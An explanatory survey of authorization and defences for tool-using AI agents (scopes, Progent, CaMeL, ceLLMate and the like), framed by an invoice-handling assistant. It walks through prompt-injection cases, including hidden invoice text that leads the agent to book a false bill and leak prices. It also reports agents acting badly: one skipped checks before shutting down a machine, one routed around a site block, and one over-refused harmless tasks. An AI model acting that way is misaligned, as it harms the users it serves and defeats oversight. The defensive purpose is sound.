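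A tool can also change after someone has approved it. Microsoft found that an MCP server could expand what it offers to do, without notice, after a team had connected it, and that the protocol had no way to detect this. In the bookkeeper's case, `add_bill` might gain an option to pay the bill immediately. A gateway that still treated the tool as only recording bills would let the payment through.

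MCP clients can subscribe to notices that a server's list of tools has changed, and since July servers have had to specify how long a client may rely on a saved copy of the list. Both measures depend on the server's operator reporting changes honestly. A platform can protect itself better by saving each tool's definition when it approves the tool, comparing every new list with the saved definitions, and blocking changed tools until someone reviews them.

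This comparison wouldn't detect a server that kept the old definition but changed the code behind it. The accounting provider's check would still apply, because every request to the ledger goes through the provider. The new code couldn't make a payment unless the server's token covered payments. But if it did, and the bookkeeper was allowed to pay bills, the provider would accept the payment, even though she had approved the tool only for recording bills.

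## Can permissions be fitted to the task instead of the application?

A scope check can't be more exact than the scopes a provider has defined, and permission to send mail normally covers every recipient. Microsoft's Outlook has these main scopes for a user's own messages:

| Scope | What it allows | What the invoice task needs |
|---|---|---|
| `Mail.ReadBasic` | Reading messages without their bodies or attachments | The attachments, since they contain the invoices |
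| `Mail.Read` | Reading the whole mailbox | Only this month's supplier invoices |
| `Mail.ReadWrite` | Creating, changing and deleting messages | Moving processed invoices to a folder, but deleting nothing |
| `Mail.Send` | Sending mail as the user | One reply per invoice, only to the supplier who sent it |

No combination of these scopes matches the bookkeeper's request, and more scopes don't necessarily help. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) counted 8 scopes for Outlook mail, 10 for Gmail and 84 for Slack, but Slack's standard permission to send a message typically covers everyone in the workspace.

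*PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) gives the example of a user who wants to send $100 to Bob but, under OAuth, has to permit bank transfers in general. The control plane can enforce narrower limits itself, as in the execution context, but someone or something has to work out the right limits for each task.

### Putting the amount in the request

OAuth has had a standard for more exact requests since 2023. With RFC 9396, called Rich Authorization Requests, an application can send a structured description of the access it wants. For the $480 bill, it might contain:

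```json
{
  "type": "bill_entry",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "supplier": "Northgate Paper",
  "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "480.00" }
}
```

The authorization server can show these details to the bookkeeper and attach the ones she approves to the token. The accounting service then checks each request against those details, so it would refuse a bill for $4,800 or one from another supplier. The standard defines only a few common fields, such as `actions`, so the accounting provider would have to create the `bill_entry` type and enforce it.

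Timing is a problem for agents. The assistant hasn't read the invoices when the bookkeeper connects her account, so it doesn't know the amounts yet, and neither does anyone else. Once the control plane had the amounts, it would have to return to the authorization server, and the bookkeeper would have to approve the list.

Some limits can't be stated as fixed values. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", where the permitted amount depends on the balance. The paper presents PAuth, in which submitting the task is itself the authorization. Services permit the operations that the task implies, and no permission remains afterwards. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a task into operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may produce a broader permission than the user intended.

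### Choosing scopes from a plan

MiniScope keeps the provider's existing scopes and tries to grant as few as possible. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it expects to make. A solver then finds the cheapest set of scopes that allows every call:

minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, with at least one suitable scope chosen for each call

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and each scope is weighted by the number of operations it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more operations than necessary. Suppose two calls each have their own scope that allows three operations, and a third scope covers both calls and allows four operations in total. The two narrower scopes could together permit six operations, while the shared scope permits four.

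MiniScope asks the user to approve any scopes she hasn't already granted. She can approve them once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope checks each call against her approvals and attaches the real credentials itself. If a hostile email led the assistant to add "delete this message" to its plan, the bookkeeper would see a request for permission to delete mail.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with about 2,600 requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They measured how narrow the permissions were, how long the software took and how often it interrupted the user, but not how many tasks the agents completed or how many attacks MiniScope stopped. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed a confirmation, depending on the user's habits. A simulated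 security-conscious user had to confirm a quarter as often as under a system that required separate approval for each type of operation.

They also applied the solver to the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used in 2025, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only tools for reading. Those tools needed scopes covering 32 operations, but the connector requested scopes covering 50, including changing and deleting mail. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope with a similar excess. This may be the most useful result, because a company can find such excess without changing how its agent works.

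However, counting operations is a crude way to measure risk. MiniScope treats Google Calendar's `events.public.readonly` scope as more powerful than `events.readonly` because it allows more operations. But the name `events.public.readonly` suggests that this scope reveals only public events, which would make it safer for most users.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. One set might let the assistant send mail and another let it edit the ledger, with neither containing the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose a set and doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique.

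The solver also takes the agent's plan as given. If the agent plans to upload invoices to an outside conversion service when it could read them locally, MiniScope finds the narrowest permissions for the upload. Agents often make such choices. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

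### Rules on tool calls

Even with the smallest set of scopes, the assistant could still write to any address. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the limits on the arguments of each tool call. Rules for the invoice assistant might be:

```text
allow search_mail  when sender in SUPPLIERS
allow add_bill     when amount <= 1000
allow send_reply   when to in SUPPLIERS
```

Progent blocks any call that its rules don't allow, so a hostile invoice couldn't get the assistant to write to a stranger or change a bank account. It could still get the assistant to enter a false $900 bill in the ledger.

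A language model writes the rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material. It can propose changes as the agent learns more, such as restricting a reply to one supplier. Progent then uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether the new rules allow only calls that the old ones did. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

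*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval. The check doesn't depend on why the model proposed the change, so a successful prompt injection still can't widen the rules unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Muruaga also used, and on ASB, which has ten agent scenarios and five types of attack. Both the agent and the rule-writing model were GPT-4o. Without Progent, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo and 70.3% of those on ASB succeeded. With it, 1.0% and 3.9% succeeded, and agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In both tests, Progent automatically approved every request to widen the rules, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

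On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the user's original request. The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones.

GPT-4o is an old model that was easy to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent would probably prevent fewer attacks with current models, but its rules would also block mistakes that involve no attacker.

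### Permissions on resources

A Progent rule applies to one tool, so an import tool that reached the same ledger would need its own rule. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead. For example, a permission might cover reading calendar events from June 2026, written `Year(2026)::Month(June)`, whichever tool or web page the agent uses.

Each application must supply a function that turns a call and its arguments into the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If an agent requests events for June and July but has permission only for June, July remains and AC4A refuses the call. For an agent that uses a browser, AC4A hides the parts of the page the agent isn't allowed to see.

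Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June's events, the agent could not read July's or add an event in June. It needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the credit card. AC4A blocked or allowed every step as intended, but the two demonstrations give no rates for completed tasks, blocked attacks or saved prompts, so the results are not directly comparable with Progent's.

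AC4A is also weaker at limiting amounts. To allow purchases under $200, a developer would have to define them as a separate kind of resource, whereas a Progent rule needs one comparison. The functions that describe each application also need maintenance, which Sharma and Grossman consider the main practical limitation. If a function lists only January for a call that also reads part of February, AC4A won't detect the error.

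### Tokens that can only become narrower

All these systems need a component that checks each call against a stored policy. Another approach puts the limits in the token, so an agent can restrict the token before passing it on, without contacting the server that issued it.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with HMAC, a hash function that uses a secret key. The accounting provider has a key *k* and creates a token for the assistant with the signature *s*₀. The assistant can then add a condition, such as a $1,000 limit, and compute a new signature:

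*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "amount ≤ 1000")

The agent gives a sub-agent the identifier, the condition and *s*₁. The sub-agent can add further conditions in the same way, but it can't remove the first because it can't recover *s*₀ from *s*₁. The provider recomputes the signatures from *k* and checks every condition.

Prakash (2026) notes in *AIP* that any service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key and could therefore forge one. This matters little when one provider issues and checks its own tokens, but more when several companies are involved. AIP, the Agent Identity Protocol, uses public-key signatures, which a service can check without being able to create them. The first block of an AIP token sets the permissions, budget, expiry and maximum number of handovers. Each agent that hands on work adds a signed block with its reasons and any further limits. A block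 that would widen the permissions makes the token invalid.

Prakash's software rejected all 600 attacks in a test covering six types of attack. In a trial with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Checking a longer token is more complicated. *InterSAGE* (2026), a competing proposal, points out that the service has to run a rule engine to evaluate AIP's conditions at every handover.

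Such a token lets an agent restrict the permissions it passes on but doesn't require it to. If an attacker controlled the assistant, it could give a sub-agent everything the assistant's own token allows. In Muruaga's design, software outside the model calculates each sub-agent's permissions, so the assistant can't choose them. A budget in a token also doesn't reflect what other agents have spent, so the control plane still has to track shared limits.

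### When a model chooses the permissions

Writing rules by hand for every task would take longer than doing many of the tasks. A model could write them instead, but it can make mistakes, and injected text may influence it.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's solver with five models that received the same plans and were told to choose the fewest permissions. GPT-5's choices allowed 3–12% more operations on average than the solver's, depending on the type of task. Qwen 3, a smaller open model, allowed 28–119% more. The models did worse when a task involved several applications. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors. But once the plan and the scopes are known, a solver is cheaper to run and more reliable.

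A harder problem is deciding whether the requested permissions suit the task at all. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, give this job to the authorization server. A trusted proxy sends the server the user's original words, and a model there judges whether each scope the agent requests is suitable. They tested this with GPT-4o on synthetic tasks for 352 tools from 12 MCP servers, mixing appropriate requests with inappropriate ones:

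| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved | Approved tools that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | 81% |

The errors add up because a task can fail if the server refuses any tool it needs. The rate of wrongful refusals reached 78% when counted over whole three-tool tasks. The matcher did better on a public dataset whose tasks mention the necessary actions more explicitly, approving 86% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks. The bookkeeper's request is less explicit than those tasks but more explicit than the first set, since it mentions mail and bills but not the attachment a bill may need.

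A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and no wording in an invoice can change it. But its author has to anticipate the task, while El Helou and colleagues' matcher can handle a request that nobody foresaw. With error rates like these, I would be wary of letting a matcher grant access alone. It could more safely propose permissions within limits that fixed rules enforce.

Progent works roughly this way. The design for coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets the limits even earlier. A model predicts which permissions the task needs before it sees any of the project's files or tool output. The host program uses the prediction to set the maximum permissions for the whole task, and sub-agents can receive only permissions within that maximum.

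Limiting an agent's permissions in advance works badly when the task depends on what the agent reads. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The need for Slack becomes clear only when the agent opens the email, and an attacker's instructions could arrive in the same mailbox. Either the agent stops or someone has to approve more access. AC4A also has a mode in which a model grants itself missing permissions without approval, and Sharma and Grossman describe that mode as "not secure at all" beyond keeping a log.

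Developers can also train models to delegate more carefully. In an example from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a trained model divided an investigation of satellite images among three sub-agents. It gave them narrower access to tools and files than the untrained model did, and still completed the task. Such training makes excessive permissions less common, but a platform still needs a check to catch the model's mistakes.

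The format of permissions also matters when a person has to approve them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes translating the user's instructions into structured permissions that people can review and audit. The bookkeeper could then correct a list of suppliers before the run, which is easier than judging whether a sentence covers each supplier.

### Access that an agent acquires during a run

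During a task, an agent may also gain access that nobody assessed at the start. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant is allowed to open a free account with a document-conversion service, and the service returns a key that also lets its holder publish files. Nobody has decided whether the assistant may use such a key.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, separate permission to acquire something from permission to use it. In their example, an agent may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The price, the order and the delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. Their design divides the purchase into six steps:

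propose → reserve → dispatch → quarantine → resolve → activate

The platform approves the proposal, reserves the money and sends the order. A broker that the agent can't access then holds whatever the provider returns. Software reads the provider's records to determine what the new resource can do. If the platform then allows the task to use the resource, the agent gets a handle to it, but still needs a single-use permit for each protected action. A refund doesn't restore the agent's right to acquire another resource if the first credential still works.

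Cloud companies already make a similar distinction. AWS separates permission to start a server from permission to attach a particular role to it, and Google Cloud has a comparable rule for service accounts. Zhu and Wang want one method that also covers accounts, credentials and other agents.

Zhu and Wang's software accepted all 20 harmless sequences in its main test and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test with Docker containers, both legitimate requests succeeded and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container. Zhu and Wang designed these cases themselves, so the results show that the software follows their rules, but they don't show how it would handle a provider they hadn't modelled. Their proofs also assume that every new resource passes through the broker. In Microsoft's GitHub incident, the agent saved its new tokens directly to its own machine, where a broker could not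 have quarantined them.

### Conditions on repeated delegation

*Overlaying Governance* treats each delegation in a chain of agents as a contract with conditions, which the system checks at each request. An employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while it runs inside the company's network, and that agent might pass part of the job to another under stricter conditions. Each handover must narrow the resources covered, for instance to proposals but not budgets.

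The framework builds on relationship-based access control, in which permissions follow from recorded relationships. For example, a person can open a document because she belongs to the team that owns its folder. The framework adds agents, delegations and their limits to these records without rewriting the company's existing rules. An agent's request must satisfy both the existing rules and the new ones. If the bookkeeper moved to another team and lost access to a ledger, her agents would lose access too, even if nobody updated their permissions.

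This works where the company controls the records. An outside accounting provider would have to adopt the framework or leave the checks to the company's gateway.

The framework's software uses OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine. OpenFGA's *Task Based Authorization* describes a simpler use already available to developers, which is to give a task its own permissions, such as the right to edit one project. The application then checks both the user's access and the task's.

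### What is available now?

| Approach | Who has to support it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Structured requests under RFC 9396 | The authorization server and the service | Published standard, but each provider has to define its own request types |
| Separate permission to attach an identity to a new server | The cloud provider | In use at AWS and Google Cloud |
| Permissions for individual tasks | The application's developer | Documented in OpenFGA |
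| MiniScope, Progent and AC4A | The agent platform; for AC4A, also someone who describes each application | Research software |
| AIP tokens | Every agent and service that handles them | Trial implementations in Python and Rust |
| Matching scopes to tasks | The authorization server and a trusted proxy | Research experiment |
| Quarantine for acquired resources | The platform, with a way to inspect each provider's resources | Research software, tested locally |
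| Conditions on repeated delegation | Whoever runs the authorization system | Research software |

Progent is probably the closest of the research systems to everyday use. Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two common agent toolkits, and the mail or accounting provider doesn't have to change anything. Companies are also building simpler controls into their products. Imbue's *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents* describes an agent that sorts unread mail and should be able to list and read messages but not delete or answer them. Imbue's tool, Latchkey, connects agents directly to web services, so its permissions apply to web requests.

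Zhou and Zhang find that MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, standardize only coarse scopes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the agent toolkits it audited let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default don't check whether each call is authorized. A developer who used one of these toolkits to give the invoice assistant a mail tool would have to add the check on recipients.

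## What can an agent still do wrong when every permission check passes?

A dishonest supplier can get money and information out of the bookkeeper's company without stealing a token. Suppose Northgate Paper, which is on her supplier list, emails an invoice for $900 of paper that nobody ordered. Text too pale to notice states that she has already approved the order. It also asks the assistant to include the other paper suppliers' current prices in its reply. If the model goes along with both, the platform's checks come out as follows:

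| Check | Adding the $900 bill | Sending the prices |
|---|---|---|
| Token's issuer, expiry and audience | Valid | Valid |
| Scope | Covers adding bills | Covers sending mail |
| The bookkeeper's own rights | She may add bills of up to $5,000 | She may write to suppliers |
| Rules on tool arguments | Under the $1,000 limit | Northgate is on the list |
| Execution context | Within the remaining budget | The task includes replies to suppliers |

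If the company pays the outstanding bills in its ledger every Friday, Northgate gets its $900, although the assistant never had permission to pay anyone.

Zhou and Zhang trace some of these failures to limits that get lost between components. For example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The platform records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending any mail, so the mail service would deliver any message to anyone. The bookkeeper's platform does better because it checks the recipient, but nobody set a limit on what a reply may contain. Also, a list of suppliers and amounts doesn't show whether the company ordered the paper.

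### How often do injections succeed?

The false bill might go through without any hidden text because it looks like an ordinary invoice, but sending the prices requires a successful prompt injection.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often injections succeed against five models with no added defence. The study adapted the AgentDojo benchmark so that one agent hands work to several specialized agents, and ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each model. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1% against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 0.0% against GPT-5.5.

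A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model recognized the attack. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the harmless tasks, so it may also have been too weak to carry out the attacker's tasks. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Zero successes in 949 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%.

Results depend as much on the choice of attacks as on the choice of model. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test, but in the Trajectory Labs test of coding agents, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against the later GPT-5.6 Sol when no reviewer checked its actions. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the older Gemini 2.5 Flash without defences, and 50.4% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with 34.7% of newly generated ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating their finding of no successful attacks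 as evidence of general immunity. They cite a large test in which attackers who adapted to their targets had some success against every frontier model.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the most common labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. When a program combines several values, the result gets the strictest of their labels. A total that includes one figure from an untrusted invoice is therefore untrusted.

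CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind (2025), combines such labels with a strict division of work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program, but never sees outside material. A quarantined model reads outside material but has no tools. For Northgate's message, the program might be:

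```python
mail = find_mail(sender="Northgate Paper")
bill = quarantined_model("Find the number and amount", mail)
add_bill(supplier="Northgate Paper", amount=bill.amount)
send_reply(to=supplier_list["Northgate Paper"],
           text="We have entered invoice " + bill.number)
```

1. The privileged model writes all four steps before anyone opens the message.
2. An interpreter runs the first step and stores the message as `mail`. It labels the message with its source, outside mail, and with the people who may read it, in this case the company and Northgate.
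3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns a number and an amount. Both values inherit the message's labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the company's policies to the labels of the arguments. If they pass, it adds the bill and sends the reply.

The hidden request for prices doesn't affect these steps, because the quarantined model may read it but can't add a step to the program. The labels also help if the bookkeeper's own request requires the assistant to look up prices. Another supplier's price list would list only that supplier and the company as permitted readers, so a policy could stop the interpreter from sending it to Northgate.

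The false bill is harder to stop because the attacker only has to supply a value for a step that is already in the program. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that would help with payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point in every possible run". Under this rule, whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. A similar rule for `add_bill` would block the $900 bill, but it would also block every genuine invoice, because all invoices arrive by mail, which is untrusted.

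The company therefore needs exceptions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from declassification, which releases restricted data. For example, the company could endorse an amount only if it matches a purchase order in its own records. This check would stop Northgate's bill. Asking the quarantined model whether the bookkeeper approved the order, and accepting only "yes" or "no", would not be enough. Zhou and Zhang point out that a one-word answer can still decide whether confidential data leave a company, and here the answer would come from the invoice, which is not an authoritative source on what the bookkeeper approved. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists principled rules for relaxing labels among the open problems.

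### What CaMeL costs, and how others have extended it

CaMeL stops nearly all injections in AgentDojo, but papers differ on how much it limits the agent's ability to complete tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. An agent protected by SecureClaw, a competing defence, completed 59.

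Peters-Gill and colleagues found a performance loss between these two on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Much of the difficulty comes from writing the whole program in advance. The privileged model has to specify how to process a tool's output before seeing it, so developers must describe the format of every output. CaMeL also struggles with requests such as "do what Alice's email asks", because the steps are in untrusted text.

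*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) relaxes the first restriction with a system called FIDES. Its planning model chooses one action at a time, and the system hides untrusted results from the model. On the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES could perform a wide range of tasks, though it did modestly worse than unprotected agents.

CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so a forbidden step near the end can waste all the work before it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the program before it starts. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the program. The rules can also cover the order of events, such as requiring confirmation before a machine goes offline. CaMeLoT treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

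Teams of agents need another extension. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the team. Each agent keeps outside data away from its own privileged model but can include that data in a message to the next agent, whose privileged model treats the message as instructions. In their demonstration, a team told to send a colleague a summary of job applicants also sent it to an outside address. In the bookkeeper's case, the agent that reads invoices could pass Northgate's hidden text to the one that writes replies.

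The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. The first carries instructions to the next agent's privileged model. The second carries outside data, with their labels, and keeps the data hidden from that model. Across the five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, adding the second channel reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

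None of these systems prevents false data from affecting which of its existing steps a program runs. If the program puts overdue bills at the top of Friday's payments, Northgate can get paid sooner by falsely marking its invoice overdue.

### Asking a person

When the labels aren't enough to decide a question, the platform can ask a person. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can currently read without approval, but it needs a person's approval for every change and is blocked from deleting anything. If the bookkeeper's platform did the same, a dozen invoices would produce two dozen approval requests, one for each bill and one for each reply.

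She probably wouldn't read them all carefully. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after seeing many harmless ones. Other tasks can produce far more requests. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, which could lead to hundreds of calls in a few seconds.

Microsoft considers its rule safe but crude, because it treats restarting a test machine like shutting down a critical one. It is building a guard outside the agent's reasoning that rates each action by three things:

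- **The operation.** Adding a bill is less serious than changing a supplier's bank account.
- **The target.** A mistake in a regular supplier's record could affect many payments.
- **The evidence.** A purchase order in the company's records supports a bill, but a claim in the invoice doesn't.

Low-risk actions with current evidence go ahead, but actions on critical targets or with too little evidence wait for a person. Stopping for missing evidence would have helped when the Azure agent shut down a virtual machine after only three of its five checks.

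In the bookkeeper's run, eleven bills with matching purchase orders could go through, and she would have to review only Northgate's. This should make her more likely to notice that nobody ordered the paper. But the guard can wrongly approve an action, and then nobody reviews it. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and has published no error rates for it.

How the assistant asks for approval also matters. South describes an OpenID standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, that sends the request to the user's phone or another device with a message about the action. The assistant can work on other invoices while it waits. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping calls that carry out one decision and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. They also describe a planner, Prudentia, that separates approval of an action from permission to trust the data behind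 it. That separation would suit the $900 bill, because the bookkeeper may be happy for the assistant to add bills but has no reason to trust this one.

### Responses between yes and no

A platform has more options than allowing an action, refusing it or asking someone. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines six:

| Response | What the platform does | Example from the invoice run |
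|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a condition is settled | Wait while the platform rechecks the bookkeeper's access |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to a person or a more authorized agent | Ask the finance director about the paper order |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Finish the run without permission to send mail |
| Modify | Rewrites the action before it happens | Remove other suppliers' prices from the reply |
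| Defer | Holds the action until a condition is met or a deadline passes | Add the bill once a purchase order appears |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier point and reverses later actions | Void the bill |

In this architecture, the reasoning plane decides what should happen, and four other components carry out the decision in the network, the identity system, the machine that runs the agent, and the data. An action goes ahead only if every component involved carries out its part.

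The platform can intervene at seven points in the agent's work, from planning to logging, but an ordinary permission check usually happens only when the agent calls a tool. Intervening earlier is often easier. For instance, once the platform has determined that the task only requires confirming receipt, it can keep price lists out of the assistant's searches, so it doesn't have to find prices in a finished reply.

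If the platform modifies an action, the agent continues as if the modified version had been its own, so it may later rely on something that never happened. For example, if the platform removed an attachment from a reply, the assistant might later tell the supplier to look at the missing attachment.

Tallam's test software makes each decision in a few millionths of a second, but nobody has yet tested the full architecture with agents on a live benchmark. Someone also has to write the rules for when to narrow or defer. Without a rule about purchase orders, the $900 bill would still go through.

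### When the agent uses a logged-in browser

So far the assistant has used tools made for software, but some agents operate a browser in which the user has already signed in. After a login, a website gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser returns with every request. The site treats each request with that cookie as the user's own. There are no scopes to check, so an assistant using the bookkeeper's session could delete bills or change bank accounts even if she only wanted it to add a bill.

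South says that such agents bypass the controls on software interfaces and that services can hardly distinguish them from their users. A proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, would let agent platforms sign their requests. The accounting provider could then identify the platform that sent a request, but the signature wouldn't limit what the agent may do.

Rules on tool arguments don't help much with a browser agent, because its main tools are clicking and typing. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that a click at the same position can have different effects depending on the page and screen size. When they blocked one agent from going directly to a site, it reached the site through a search engine.

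#### Chrome's limits on sites

Google's Chrome limits the sites an agent may use. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of sites for each session. The agent may read from sites on the first list, and may read, click and type on sites on the second. A separate gating function that never sees untrusted web content decides whether a site is relevant to the task. If a page contains material from a site on neither list, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't show that material to the model.

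The first version, which Google described in December 2025 before releasing the agent features, used only the second list. Google planned to adjust the design after seeing how it affected people's tasks.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the web page, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits some sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Before buying something, making a payment or sending a message, the agent is supposed to ask for permission or let the user complete the step.

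The lists stop an agent that is working on invoices from opening the bookkeeper's bank account, but they don't distinguish between actions on the same site. Her task requires clicking and typing in both the mailbox and the ledger, so the lists let the agent delete a bill as well as add one, and copy prices from one site to the other. The critic and the confirmations have to catch any wrong actions the lists allow. The critic might well approve a $900 bill, since entering bills is her stated goal.

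#### Planning without seeing the screen

CaMeL can also control a browser, though with difficulty. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), the privileged model writes a program for the whole task without seeing the screen, so the program has to allow for every pop-up and login page that might appear. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

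Hidden instructions on a page couldn't add steps to the program, but misleading buttons and images could make the quarantined model report something false. The program might then take a branch that suited the attacker, such as following a link to a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and consulting a second model, but found ways around both. Labels are less useful here because a policy can't specify much about a click.

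#### Filtering web requests

Meng and colleagues' browser extension, ceLLMate, checks the web requests the browser sends, where an action has a clear meaning again. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a request to change anything on the site.

The website, or someone it trusts, publishes a list of its requests and what each one does, along with policies that allow or forbid them. For the accounting service, one request might add a bill and another might delete one. A language model reads the bookkeeper's task, but no outside material, and chooses the policies the task needs. It can also set limits, such as a maximum amount. After the bookkeeper reviews the choice, only she can change it. The extension can also count requests, since an agent with a $50 limit on each purchase could otherwise make two purchases of $49.

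Three models from 2025 chose the correct policies for at least 94% of tasks in each of three groups: shopping, travel and software projects. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in limits for shopping tasks, getting 81% to 97% correct. Some errors gave the agent too much access and others too little. In one error, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart.

To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. They wrote twelve scripts that attempted harmful actions, such as deleting projects and creating access tokens, on GitLab, a site for software projects. The policies allowed the agent only to read and write issues, and ceLLMate blocked all twelve scripts. ceLLMate increased page-loading time by 7.25% to 15%, depending on the length of the site's list.

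All twelve attacks required actions that the policies didn't allow. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate can't prevent misuse of an allowed action, such as a harmful comment on an issue. Similarly, it could stop an agent from deleting bills but would let the $900 bill through if its policy allowed bills of up to $1,000. It also needs an accurate list for each site, and it doesn't cover WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates.

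### What the log has to contain

If the false bill gets through, the accounting provider's log may be little help in working out how it happened. South notes that services often record an agent's action as if the user had performed it. In that case, the bookkeeper would appear to have entered the bill herself.

A token that names both the user and the agent solves part of this problem. Tallam's design also logs the whole chain of delegation, the decision, the rules behind it, and whether each part of the platform carried it out. Identifiers link each entry to the original request and to other agents' entries. For the $900 bill, the log should show that the assistant was acting for the bookkeeper, in which run, and which rule allowed the bill.

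The log entry should also show where the amount came from. Microsoft asks in its design reviews whether the platform can identify the evidence behind every important action. An entry that links the $900 to Northgate's message and shows that no purchase order supported the amount would let an investigator find other bills with the same fault. CaMeL keeps this information in its labels, while an ordinary log of tool calls contains only the amount.

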